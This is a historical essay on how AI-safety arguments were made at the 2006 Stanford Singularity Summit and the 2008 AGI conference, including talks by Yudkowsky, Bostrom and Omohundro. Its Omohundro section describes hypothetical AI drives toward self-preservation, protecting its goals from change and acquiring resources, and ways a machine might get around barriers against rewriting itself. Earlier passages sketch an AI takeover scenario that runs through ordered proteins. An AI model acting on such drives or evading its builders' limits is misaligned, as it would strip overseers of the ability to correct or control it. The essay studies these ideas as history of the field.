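# Arguing for AI safety at the AGI conferences and the Singularity Summits, 2006–2012

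## The case for AI safety in 2006 and the two kinds of conference

Between 2006 and 2012, a small group of researchers and writers argued publicly that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity unless its builders took great care over its goals. They did so mainly at two series of meetings. The Singularity Summits were public events for technologists, investors and anyone else interested in the future. The Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) conferences were research meetings for people trying to build machines that could handle the full range of human intellectual tasks.

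### The argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of a small non-profit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was the main author of the case. In the summer of 2006 he circulated a draft chapter for an academic book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008. He described the chapter in a message as the new standard introduction to the subject. Hibbard (2006), in *Re*, quoted that message back to him on several mailing lists, including one for AGI researchers.

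The case starts from the claim that machines may surpass people. Yudkowsky (2006) thought readers underrated this possibility because the word "intelligence" made them compare Einstein with an ordinary person, when the better comparison was between a human and a mouse. On a scale that starts at the amoeba, everyone from the village idiot to Einstein fits into one small dot. People dominate other species because of abilities those species lack, and the same abilities produced guns and money. Yudkowsky saw no reason for AI to climb this scale and then stop forever at the human dot.

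The next part of the case is self-improvement. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) quotes this condition in a history of the field.

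Yudkowsky (2007) compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.9, the sequence would die out after a total of ten improvements. If it were 1.1, the fiftieth round alone would bring more than a hundred. Nobody in 2006 could measure the average for AI, because no AI of the relevant kind existed. An explosion too fast for people to respond to is called a hard takeoff, and a gradual one is called a soft takeoff.

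The argument also depends on a claim about goals, because speed alone would harm nobody. People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works because all humans share one basic brain design. "AI" covers every other possible design, and Yudkowsky argued that two AI systems could differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. A machine might harm people without hating them, simply by ignoring them and putting their molecules to other uses. Ben Goertzel, the AGI researcher who helped start the conferences, summarised the view this way in order to dispute it, in an essay that IEET, a technology-ethics institute, published in 2010.

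A builder's good intentions would not be enough either. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had suggested in 2001 that engineers could train machines to recognise expressions of human happiness and then hard-wire that recognition as the machines' values. Yudkowsky objected that a very capable machine might satisfy such a goal by making vast numbers of tiny smiley faces. Hibbard disputed the criticism. Yudkowsky (2006) replied in *Re* that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, but he had singled Hibbard out because Hibbard had put the idea in print.

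In a five-minute talk in 2007, Yudkowsky described one way a program on a computer could do physical damage. The AI works out how proteins fold, emails a DNA sequence to a company that makes proteins to order, and receives molecules that assemble themselves into a tiny machine. That machine builds better ones, and within days the AI has its own manufacturing technology. He presented this as hypothetical, and the scenario depends on molecular nanotechnology, which did not exist.

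If one accepts all of that, safety has to come from the design. Yudkowsky compared this to building bridges. An engineer cannot say whether an arbitrary heap of steel will carry 30 tons, but can choose a structure simple enough to understand and show that it will. He wanted AI to be built the same way, and used "Friendly AI" to mean a powerful AI designed so that its goals remain good for people. He introduced the term in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which set out design features meant to produce a benevolent machine. In the 2006 draft, he wrote that ignorance of how to build one was not deadly so long as the builders knew they were ignorant, but that catastrophe would come from researchers who assembled a working system out of parts they did not understand and felt sure it would turn out friendly.

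These steps were conjectures, and some were more secure than others. It is fairly easy to grant that a machine's goals need not resemble human ones. Most of the disagreement was about the hard takeoff, because a slow rise would let people notice bad behaviour and correct it, whereas a sudden one would leave them with whatever the first system happened to pursue. Goertzel's objections of October 2010 were largely about this point. The argument also lacked a middle step explaining why a machine with a harmless task, such as playing chess, would threaten anybody. Steve Omohundro tried to supply one with his argument about "drives", which he took to Memphis in March 2008.

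Yudkowsky admitted that he had no statistics like those for asteroid strikes and no major earlier works to cite. He thought this made AI more worrying. A sceptic could equally take it as a reason to dismiss the subject, and some did. Burden recounts that the astronomer Martin Rees, for example, placed writers on the singularity at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and likened their belief to the Christian expectation of the Rapture.

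### What people meant by "singularity"

The Institute and its Summits were both named after the word "singularity", which speakers used in several senses. Yudkowsky distinguished three of them in September 2007. The first, accelerating change, is mainly associated with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). On this view, each advance in technology helps produce the next, so progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves that forecasters can use to predict dates. In the press release for the first Summit, which Yudkowsky (2006) sent to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test by holding a conversation as convincingly as a person.

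The novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularized the word "singularity", used it instead to mean a point beyond which prediction fails. He reasoned that anyone who could foresee the moves of a superhuman mind would have to be as clever as that mind. Yudkowsky cared about the remaining sense, Good's intelligence explosion.

The modest forms of the three ideas support one another, but the strong forms contradict one another. Someone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099 assumes that the world after superhuman AI is predictable, which Vinge denied, and that superhuman AI would not speed the curve up, which contradicts the idea of an intelligence explosion. The difference mattered for safety because society would see the change coming for decades if it followed Kurzweil's curves. An intelligence explosion could start inside a single project, and the outcome would then depend on how that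 project's engineers had designed their system.

Outsiders often missed the distinction. When the science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, he assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. Horgan recalled in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the interview did not go well.

### The Singularity Institute and its circle

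Yudkowsky, who never attended college, founded the Institute in 2000 with money from supporters Brian and Sabine Atkins. It first aimed to build safe advanced AI itself. It later turned from hastening such AI to studying the dangers, though Burden could not determine when. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a name that now appears on many of its older documents.

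The Singularity Institute was very small. The 2006 press release names two of its people, Yudkowsky as research fellow and Tyler Emerson as executive director, and Goertzel later likened it to a small start-up. Yudkowsky wrote in his 2006 draft that research on Friendly AI needed considerably more funding than it had, but he did not want a flood of it. He predicted that a hundred million dollars from the Gates Foundation would lead a thousand scientists to rewrite their grant proposals without making any of them curious about the problem. He preferred grants lasting several years for young researchers who had become interested in it on their own. With that outlook, the institute needed recruits at least as much as donors, which probably helps explain why it put effort into public meetings. Yudkowsky ended his 2007 talk by appealing to listeners to come and speak to him.

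Several other people recur throughout these years. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, founded the university's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. His earlier paper had given the wider worry its vocabulary. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) considered dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and included machine intelligence among them, alongside nanotechnology and nuclear war. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, ran the hedge fund Clarium Capital, which co-sponsored the first Summit. His larger role as a funder appears later, in San Francisco in August 2010. Goertzel worked at Novamente, a company developing AGI software. Omohundro was a computer scientist who had turned to the theory of machines that redesign themselves. His lecture on the subject to Stanford's computer systems colloquium is available with slides and a transcript in *Stanford Computer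 Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007).

### Why not an ordinary AI conference?

In 2006 most AI researchers, the obvious audience for a warning about AI, were not working on general intelligence. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, describes how mainstream AI gradually moved towards special-purpose solutions during the 1970s and 1980s, partly because general intelligence had proved so hard. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, called such work "narrow AI" and gave chess, medical diagnosis and driving as examples. A researcher improving a diagnostic program had little professional reason to think about what a superhuman mind might do.

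Yudkowsky wrote that it was already daring to discuss human-level AI in a field with a record of broken promises, more daring to discuss AI beyond the human level, and still more daring to propose precautions against it. He described AGI as unfashionable and Friendly AI as "entirely off the radar". It was also hard to write a conference paper on the subject, because such papers normally build on earlier ones and he had found virtually none.

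Mainstream AI was not completely closed, although Yudkowsky and Wang, who both stood outside it, had an interest in describing it that way. At a 2006 symposium of AAAI, the main American AI society, Wang argued for general-purpose systems and complained in his paper *Artificial Intelligence* that the field "is not what it should be". By his account, calls for a return to the field's original goal came from both inside and outside mainstream AI between about 2004 and 2007. A researcher could therefore raise general intelligence at an established meeting. Getting a hearing there for its dangers was harder, and the people who wanted one mostly went elsewhere.

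### A public stage and a research conference

The Institute, Kurzweil and Thiel founded the Summit in 2006. The organisers chose and invited the speakers, so advocates of safety could put their own case on the programme without a referee's approval. But they had to share the programme with other subjects. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists talks on life extension, personal genomics and financial markets alongside those on AI. It describes a typical meeting as having about 25 speakers over two days and an audience of more than 800, though the audience figure is the organisers' own, from a page promoting the event.

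The AGI series grew out of a much smaller workshop, which the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute held in Bethesda, Maryland, on 20 and 21 May 2006, a week after the first Summit. Wang puts attendance at around 40 researchers. KurzweilAI's *PowerPoints for First Artificial General Intelligence workshop available* (2006) reports that the organisers hoped AI was ready to move from narrow problem-solving to "human level intelligence". The speakers included academics from Memphis, Temple and Rensselaer and an IBM researcher.

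Safety had a modest place there. *How Do We More Greatly Ensure Responsible AGI?* (Yudkowsky, Medina and colleagues, 2006) took up seven pages of the proceedings. Its six contributors included Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who also spoke at the workshop. In their introduction to the volume, Wang and Goertzel addressed eight common objections to AGI research, including "AGI is dangerous", "AGI is impossible" and "AGI is nothing but hype". The organisers treated danger as a doubt to answer on the way to building AGI. Wang later took a similar view. He held that most AGI researchers expected their work to benefit humanity, and that the way to settle the open problems was to speed up research.

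In *ANNOUNCEMENT* the following April, Goertzel (2007) invited papers for AGI-08, a larger and more formal successor to be held at the University of Memphis in March 2008. The aim was to establish AGI as a coherent field of research. Authors could submit full papers of 12 pages or position statements of five. Anonymous reviewers would assess the submissions, and the academic publisher IOS Press would print the proceedings. The programme committee's 40 members came from universities, Los Alamos National Laboratory, IBM, Intel and elsewhere, and none listed the Singularity Institute as an affiliation.

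The organisers most wanted accounts of concrete projects that already had a theory of intelligence, an engineering plan and some results. An argument that such projects might end in disaster met none of those conditions, but it could still be accepted because the call was also open to purely theoretical papers and anything else recognisably related to AGI. Unlike a Summit invitation, acceptance would show that specialists had thought the paper worth hearing, though not that they agreed with it.

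### One circle, two venues

The two series had different purposes, but many of the same people took part in both. The clearest example is Goertzel, who co-organised the AGI conferences, spoke at several Summits and for a time held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute. But by his own account, the only research he directed there was OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that the Institute and Novamente jointly started with seed money in 2008. When the Institute lost interest in OpenCog, he gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser.

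Omohundro spoke at the 2007 Summit and six months later sat on a panel that Goertzel chaired at AGI-08. Seven of the 40 people on that conference's programme committee spoke at a Summit at some point, including Goertzel and two leading theorists of general AI, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Researchers also corresponded privately. In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky thanks Goertzel, Hibbard and the AGI researcher Eric Baum for their comments.

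The overlap between the two groups did not persuade the AGI researchers of the Institute's views. Goertzel praised the Institute for giving its platform to speakers who strongly disagreed with it, and counted himself among them. But the overlap means that an AGI researcher's appearance at a Summit, or Yudkowsky's at an AGI meeting, is limited evidence that the argument reached anyone new, because the people hearing it often knew it already.

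To judge what any one meeting achieved, it helps to know who attended, how many of them were new to the subject, and where safety appeared on the programme, since a keynote, a refereed paper and a workshop after the main conference reach different people. It also helps to know how people responded, preferably from a record made at the time, and whether the meeting led to a paper, a grant, a job or a change of mind. These effects are the hardest to establish, because people who met at a conference had often met before.

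## Stanford, May 2006: a free public meeting on the singularity

The first Singularity Summit took place on Saturday 13 May 2006 in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium. The one-day event was free, although later Summits sold tickets. Peter Thiel and Tyler Emerson moderated. Eleven people gave talks, apparently in the order below, which is taken from *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*.

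| Speaker | Background | Talk |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor and author | The Singularity: a hard or soft takeoff? |
| Douglas Hofstadter | Cognitive scientist, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* | Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosopher | Artificial Intelligence and existential risks |
| Sebastian Thrun | Director of Stanford's AI laboratory | Toward human-level intelligence in autonomous cars |
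| Cory Doctorow | Science-fiction novelist | Singularity or Dark Age? |
| K. Eric Drexler | Nanotechnology pioneer | Productive Nanosystems |
| Max More | Futurist | Cognitive and Emotional Singularities |
| Christine Peterson | Nanotechnology advocate | Bringing Humanity and the Biosphere through the Singularity |
| John Smart | President of the Acceleration Studies Foundation | Searching for the Big Picture |
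| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Singularity Institute | The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion |
| Bill McKibben | Author | Being good enough |

Kurzweil returned at the end for a follow-up, and MIRI also lists a panel discussion with questions. McKibben was due to appear from Maine on a life-size 3D display.

Safety was more prominent in the advertising than one might expect with Kurzweil as the keynote speaker. The press release that Yudkowsky forwarded in April listed a question for each of nine speakers, and seven of the questions dealt in some way with whether people would stay in control or come through the change well. Peterson's question was how to bring humanity and the biosphere through it safely. The other two, Drexler's and Thrun's, were purely technical.

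### Who ran it

Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches about language, information and intelligence in people and machines, hosted the meeting. The six co-sponsors were the Singularity Institute, Thiel's Clarium Capital, Kurzweil's website, a student transhumanist group, a biotechnology company and a design studio.

People disagreed about who deserved credit for the event even before it took place. In April, the longevity blog post *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* (Fight Aging!) described the Institute as the principal driving force behind it. The post also includes a correction emailed by Emerson, who called this only "partially accurate" because it was a Stanford event that the Symbolic Systems Program was organising and the Institute was co-sponsoring. Later accounts omitted Stanford. IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (September 2007) named the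 Singularity Institute as host, and MIRI now says that it founded the conference with Kurzweil and Thiel.

Stanford was certainly the host, but the Institute seems to have done much of the work. Kurzweil's publicist, blogging from the event, wrote that Emerson and Kurzweil had led the effort. That evening there was a reception for speakers, press and "friends of the Institute". Emerson was also listed first among the press contacts, above Todd Davies, the Stanford programme's associate director. MIRI's account is therefore reasonable as a history of the series, but it leaves out the host of the first meeting. Emerson had a good reason to put the university first in 2006, since a tiny non-profit promoting a cause would look more respectable as one co-sponsor of a Stanford event.

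### Seats, sign-ups and people

The auditorium had room for about 1,800 people, who had to register in advance. Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* quotes a post by Kurzweil's publicist, who reported more than 1,800 seats filled and another 1,000 people on the waiting list. Registration was free, so signing up is weak evidence of interest. Before the event, the organisers offered seats to the first 200 people on the waiting list to respond, according to a comment on a web listing by michaelroyames (2006). The commenter decided to listen to the podcast instead.

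A publicist's remark is weaker evidence than a head count, and free events usually have some no-shows. Short Distance Ahead's *The Year Was 2006*, a much later essay written with the help of AI, puts the crowd at more than two thousand, more than the hall could seat. The safest estimate is up to about 1,800 people. Even with a few hundred empty seats, the audience would have been well above the 800 or so that MIRI gives for a typical Summit.

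### Bostrom's talk

The organisers had advertised that Bostrom would ask whether superintelligence would help reduce existential risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war. In the talk, he mostly treated AI as one of the risks.

He began by sorting risks by scope (how many people they affect), intensity (how badly they affect each person) and probability. A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk. Thinning of the ozone layer is global but might also be endurable. He classed ageing as global and "terminal", since it may kill everyone now alive, though a later generation could still find a cure. The loss of one beetle species is permanent and so affects all future generations, but hardly anyone would notice. Existential risks were in the corner of his chart where both scope and intensity are greatest, because nobody recovers from them and they affect everyone who might have lived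 later as well as everyone alive.

Bostrom relied on a handful of writers for estimates of the probability. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk at 30% over five centuries, Martin Rees had put it at 50% over one, and the judge Richard Posner had called it significant without giving a number. Bostrom's own figure was 25%. He admitted that all these numbers were "grabbed from a hat, to some extent" and that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it. He still called their agreement a consensus, which is generous for such a small, self-selected group. But he said that even a 1% or 2% chance would deserve serious attention, given what was at stake.

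He expected most of the danger to come from human activity. Humanity had survived asteroids, earthquakes and other natural hazards for more than 100,000 years, so these were unlikely to wipe it out in the next hundred, but it had no such record of surviving new technologies.

He brought up AI when dividing existential disasters into four kinds. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, and his second example, after nanotechnological weapons, was "badly programmed superintelligence". He said this was easiest to imagine if AI improved very rapidly, but that it could also be a threat in a softer takeoff. In "shrieks", an advanced future arrives but is only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. A flawed superintelligence might produce such a future, or a single uploaded human mind might enhance itself repeatedly and take over. The other two kinds were "crunches", in which humanity survives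 but never develops further, and "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation gradually loses what made it valuable.

Bostrom therefore gave AI only a few sentences in a long catalogue. He did not explain why programmers would get a superintelligence wrong, which was the part of the case Yudkowsky had worked on. But he gave the many listeners who doubted the hard takeoff a reason to keep listening.

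Bostrom also tried to explain why so few people worried. In one experiment, people said how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average barely changed with the number of birds: $80 for 2,000, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. He thought people neglected existential risk in a similar way, and told the philanthropists in the hall to bear this in mind, because even a tiny reduction in such risks might be worth more than anything else they could fund.

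He was much less sure what they should fund. Ideas that seemed good might increase the risk, so he mainly recommended research and new institutions. He listed friendly AI research as a possibility, along with disease surveillance and asteroid tracking, but did not claim that any of them was the best use of money.

### Yudkowsky's talk

Yudkowsky spoke near the end of the day. *The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007), a post on the blog Documenting the Coming Singularity, summarises his talk from the video. He opened with the same long scale of intelligence as in his draft chapter, and argued that people underrate intelligence because they spend their lives among other humans rather than mice or lizards. The blogger paraphrases him as calling intelligence the most powerful force in the universe and one of the last mysteries in science.

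He then discussed AI that could rewrite its own source code and set off the intelligence explosion I. J. Good had described. He said this explosion could change the universe more than everything people had done so far, and concluded that it was "the responsibility of this generation to shape the intelligence explosion."

That summary does not mention extinction, and it mentions Friendly AI only as something the blogger considered worth studying. This may reflect the blogger's interests, but it also fits the organisers' advertised question of how to shape the explosion "for the benefit of humanity". In the San Francisco Chronicle's preview, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, Yudkowsky had said that the outcome would be "very, very good" if people handled it well and just as bad if they did not.

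That double message confused people. In the comments under the April post on Fight Aging!, a reader, Kip Werking, complained that the Institute's members seemed far too confident of a happy outcome. Michael Anissimov, who knew the group well, replied that everyone was "horribly afraid" of disaster. Werking then quoted the Institute's website, where its stated mission was to *accelerate* the singularity and hasten its benefits. He asked why, if the singularity was so dangerous, the Institute didn't try to delay it, even by a day.

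Emerson answered that some of the web pages were four or five years out of date. The Institute wanted to find out whether Friendly AI was feasible and, if so, to build it. He thought that somebody would probably work out how to make self-improving AI eventually, and that the chances of a good outcome would be better if more capable people had studied the problem first. His position was coherent, but a newcomer who looked up the Institute after hearing Yudkowsky could easily have thought it was in a hurry.

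### Kurzweil, Hofstadter and McKibben

According to blog posts in Fight Aging!'s roundup, Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the human brain by 2020, and that within 15 years medicine would be adding a year to life expectancy every year. One blogger understood Kurzweil to be describing a world without pollution, hunger or poverty, in which even death was a "soluble problem". Kurzweil answered people who found his dates too early by citing the Human Genome Project, which he said was only 1% complete halfway through its schedule and took about five years to finish the other 99%.

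Hofstadter, who spoke next, wanted better evidence. *Is the singularity near?* (2006), an attendee's post on the blog Science and Reason, said his best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. The blogger did not see much "science" in what most of the speakers said, but thought Kurzweil and Thrun did better than the rest. Thrun hardly mentioned the singularity. He described Stanley, the driverless car that had won his team a 132-mile race across the Mojave Desert in 2005, and the blogger took the car as a fair measure of what AI could do.

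Hofstadter's complaint applied to the warnings as much as to the promises, because Bostrom, who spoke after him, admitted that his probabilities were largely guesses, and Yudkowsky had no statistics. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* quotes an interview from two years later in which Hofstadter said that Kurzweil's future, if it came, "certainly would spell the end of human life". *A Short Distance Ahead* also reports, without giving a source, that he said he would be very surprised to see anything like it within 100 to 200 years.

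McKibben objected to the goal itself. He criticised "the immortalists", said that people should aim to live and not to live forever, and argued that people were less happy than they had been 50 years earlier despite having more. This account comes from a live-blogger who called the point a "remarkably shallow platitude" and thought McKibben was attacking a position that few futurists held, so it may not do him justice. Yudkowsky thought a well-designed superintelligence would be wonderful and feared a badly designed one, whereas McKibben doubted that people should want such a future even if everything worked.

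### Hibbard's letter

Bill Hibbard had already argued with Yudkowsky over how to give machines good values. On 10 May, three days before the event, Hibbard (2006) complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that none of the speakers would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He had read their statements on the Summit's website and found no sign of it. He thought James Hughes was the obvious choice and asked why he was not on the programme.

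Hibbard wanted a public movement for regulation, like the environmental and consumer safety movements, and treaties on intelligent weapons like those on nuclear ones. Kurzweil, one of the speakers, had written that no purely technical safeguard would work, because a greater intelligence would always get round a lesser one. But he expected AI to be so closely merged with human bodies and brains that "it will reflect our values because it will be us". This did not reassure Hibbard, because some people's values had caused others a lot of misery, and a few people with vastly enhanced intelligence and ordinary competitive instincts might create a society that most others would not choose. McKibben, another speaker, wanted a total ban, which Hibbard considered politically impossible, and shameful given the good the technologies could do.

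He was hardest on Yudkowsky, whom he called very clear about the dangers and equally clear in his contempt for regulation. Hibbard believed the Institute meant to build a friendly AI first and have it take over the world before governments could react, which he thought very unlikely to happen. He agreed with the Institute that engineers should design AI not to want to harm people, but disagreed about who should make sure of it. Emerson's comments in April partly support Hibbard's account of the Institute's plan, since Emerson said it would build Friendly AI if research showed that this was feasible.

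Hibbard hoped Bostrom would raise regulation, but Bostrom's talk did not propose any for AI. The talk listed a misguided world government as a possible existential risk, though Bostrom said he was not taking sides on international governance. A correspondent suggested that Hibbard send in questions for the Summit, and he sent two messages. Hughes spoke at the 2007 Summit and joined Yudkowsky and Peterson in a dialogue with Kurzweil. It is unclear whether the letter had anything to do with the invitation.

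### What the press and the bloggers noticed

The Chronicle took the danger seriously in its preview, which opened with the question of what would happen to "mere mortals" if machines outsmarted them, and quoted Yudkowsky on getting it right or wrong. Few other newspapers covered the meeting in the first days, and Fight Aging! joked that the mainstream media were still typing up their notes.

Bloggers were quicker, and mostly wrote about Kurzweil. Fight Aging! picked out posts about long life, so its selection exaggerates that side of the day. But Science and Reason, which did not select for that topic, discussed Kurzweil, Hofstadter and Thrun at some length without mentioning Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Dick Lepre, who wrote a blog on macroeconomics, did not mention either man in his account on Daily Kos, and neither did LaBlogga (2006) in *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*. LaBlogga compared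 the Summit with the AGI workshop held in Bethesda a week later and complained that the speakers worked in isolation and did not share a vocabulary, particularly at Stanford. LaBlogga proposed a technology roadmap and regular working meetings to get theorists building things.

Lepre was "stunned" by the "reactionary" attitude of many speakers and of the audience, which he attributed to technophobia. Another blogger in Fight Aging!'s roundup reported that the most reactionary views got the loudest applause. "Reactionary" was the judgment of two bloggers who wanted faster progress, and the applause may have been for McKibben rather than for any argument about AI. Still, both came away with the impression that the Silicon Valley audience was wary.

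Lepre thought the whole thing was worth trying as long as the risk of disaster was minuscule, because the economic rewards were so large. Bostrom had argued almost the opposite at the same meeting, saying that even a small chance of losing the entire future was reason enough to spend money on reducing that chance. Lepre did not mention Bostrom's argument.

The organisers put audio of the whole day online, and eleven months later Documenting the Coming Singularity recommended the video of Yudkowsky's talk to its readers. IEET published the transcript of Bostrom's talk in September 2007, the month of the second Summit.

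## Memphis, March 2008: "The Basic AI Drives" at the first AGI conference

Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal, even winning at chess, would give a sufficiently capable machine reasons to protect itself, guard its goal against changes and gather resources. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives". He presented the argument at the second Summit, in San Francisco in September 2007, and gave a ten-minute version at the first AGI conference, in Memphis, on 3 March 2008.

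Omohundro's biography at Self-Aware Systems, a company he founded, lists a doctorate in physics from Berkeley and a post as professor of computer science at the University of Illinois. He had a stake in the subject, because the company was trying to build self-improving AI and he sat on the Singularity Institute's advisory board.

### The 2007 Summit talk

The second Summit lasted two days. In *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, Emerson (2007) announced 17 speakers and said the Institute had kept the ticket price down to $50 to attract a large audience. In *The Singularity Summit 2007*, Omohundro (2007) wrote that about 1,000 people attended, with more than 40 media outlets. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, Bailey (2007) gave a figure of about 600. Neither explained where the number came from, though Bailey, who was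 reporting for Reason magazine, had less reason to round up.

Omohundro began with the worry that nobody could predict a machine that rewrites itself, since someone who understood the current version might not understand the next one. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), he answered that economics makes such machines more predictable, because self-improvement would push every design towards the same kind of rational decision-maker.

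Omohundro expected a machine of this kind to have four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. Efficiency means getting more out of the same resources. He compared it to dividing the space in a body between the heart and the lungs. If a slightly larger heart would help more than slightly larger lungs, the heart should take some of the lungs' room, until a little extra space would be equally useful to either. A machine would divide its memory and processing power in the same way. Self-preservation would lead it to lock copies of its goals in safe places. Acquisition, the source of most of the frightening scenarios, would lead it to seek matter, energy and space, so someone building a chess machine would find that "the damn thing wants to build a spaceship". Creativity, the search for new ways to meet a goal, might lead to music, love and poetry. He feared that the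 first three drives would produce something that looked to people like an "obsessive paranoid sociopath".

He compared such machines to corporations that exist to maximise profit. J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book on giving machines a conscience, made the same comparison at the Summit. Bailey reports that Hall cited the economist Robin Hanson's remark that people already live with superhuman psychopaths, namely corporations, and are not all dead. Hall thought people had survived partly because outsiders can audit a company's books, so he wanted AI code to be open to inspection too. That is some reassurance, but a company also needs human staff and works at human speed, and a very capable AI might have neither limit.

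Bailey described Omohundro's four drives in a paragraph and wrote that, if Omohundro was right, there were good reasons to doubt that a relentless utility maximiser would be friendly to people. He ended by hoping that the Institute would build a friendly AI first. Chris Matyszczyk, a ZDNet writer, noted Omohundro's expensive leather jacket and called him "a very brave man".

### Ten minutes after the main conference

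The Memphis audience was much smaller and more specialised. More than 130 people attended the main meeting and more than 60 attended the workshop that followed, according to the conference website (AGI-08, 2008). Omohundro spoke at the workshop, so his audience was at most about half the size of the main meeting's.

The workshop was about the social, ethical and "futurological" implications of AGI. Its organisers wrote on the AGI-08 workshop page that earlier futurist conferences had not always considered the technical details. They wanted a discussion that started from the work researchers had just presented.

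In practice the programme was very mixed. AGI-08 lists eight other workshop papers in the proceedings:

- Hugo de Garis, on a possible "artilect war"
- Ben Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, on stages of ethical development in AGI systems
- J. Storrs Hall, "Engineering Utopia"
- David Hart and Goertzel, on the OpenCog software
- Bill Hibbard, on open-source AI
- Natasha Vita-More, on designing possible futures
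- Scott Livingston, Jamie Garvey and Itamar Elhanany, on the broad implications of AGI based on reinforcement learning
- Alexei Samsonovich and three co-authors, on the hard problem of consciousness

Goertzel also gave a talk on AGI and the singularity. Omohundro's paper appeared in the same volume as the technical work, so it could be cited as an academic paper. The organisers accepted 49 of the 66 papers submitted, so selection was not very strict.

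Omohundro also sat on Goertzel's panel on future research and chaired the main conference's session on reasoning. The main programme included one talk on machine ethics, in which the roboticist Ronald Arkin described how to govern the lethal behaviour of military robots. Arkin ended by joking that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro opened his workshop talk with that joke and said that even chess robots could be dangerous.

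### Why a machine would rewrite itself

Omohundro made few assumptions about the machine. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. He said he did not care what the goal was, or whether the builders had used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

Once such a system is powerful enough, it can change its own software and hardware. These changes matter more than its other actions because their effects last. Suppose a chess robot plays ten games a day and wins six. If it spends one day improving its algorithms and then wins seven games a day, it loses six wins that day and gains one on each later day. It makes up the loss after six days of play, and each day after that adds one more win than it would otherwise have had.

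A careless change could also permanently damage the goal. Omohundro therefore expected a capable system to study itself in detail before changing itself. He also expected it to state its goals clearly, even if its programmers had left them implicit in some complicated algorithm, because it would foresee that later versions of itself would make further changes and need to know what those changes were for. In his example, if an agent that loves books has a vague goal, a mutation or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist might turn it into an agent that burns them.

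Omohundro thought it was hopeless to forbid a machine to change itself. If its builders put operating-system barriers around its code, it would treat the barriers as another problem to solve. If they gave it a revulsion to altering its own source code, it might build a second machine to do the forbidden computations, or add a new layer of software on top and alter that. He pointed out that human self-improvement was already an $8 billion industry. He thought it wiser to accept that machines would want to improve themselves too, and to make sure that the improved machines behaved well.

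This part of the case depends heavily on the words "powerful enough", because it needs a machine that can model the wider world, including itself, and predict the effects of its actions. A chess program of 2008 searched positions on a board and had no representation of its own source code or power supply. In Memphis, Omohundro limited his claim to sufficiently powerful systems, but Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post from a Utrecht University project, presents the paper as an argument about AI "of the kind we already have".

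### Utility functions and the cost of going in circles

A system with several goals has to weigh them. If a robot should play both chess and checkers, it needs some way to decide between them. Economists describe such preferences with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number saying how much the agent prefers it. The agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability, given some action, and adds up the results:

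Expected utility of an action = Σ (probability of outcome × utility of outcome)

The machine picks the action with the highest expected utility. Its beliefs supply the probabilities and its preferences supply the utilities. Because beliefs and preferences are separate, a very well-informed machine could have any preferences at all.

Omohundro expected machines to choose in this way because of the expected utility theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s and later economists extended. By his account, an agent can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return, unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by the standard rules of probability.

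The simplest case is a circular preference. Omohundro's example was someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Some invented fares show the damage. The traveller starts in Memphis and pays $120 to go to Chicago, which is better. New York is better still, so the next ticket costs $150. Memphis beats New York, and the flight home costs $180. The traveller is now back in Memphis, $450 poorer, and has just as much reason to set off again. After ten circuits the loss is $4,500. No utility function can describe these preferences, because Memphis would need a higher number than New York, New York a higher number than Chicago, and Chicago a higher number than Memphis. (At the Summit, Omohundro had used San Francisco, Palo Alto and Berkeley.)

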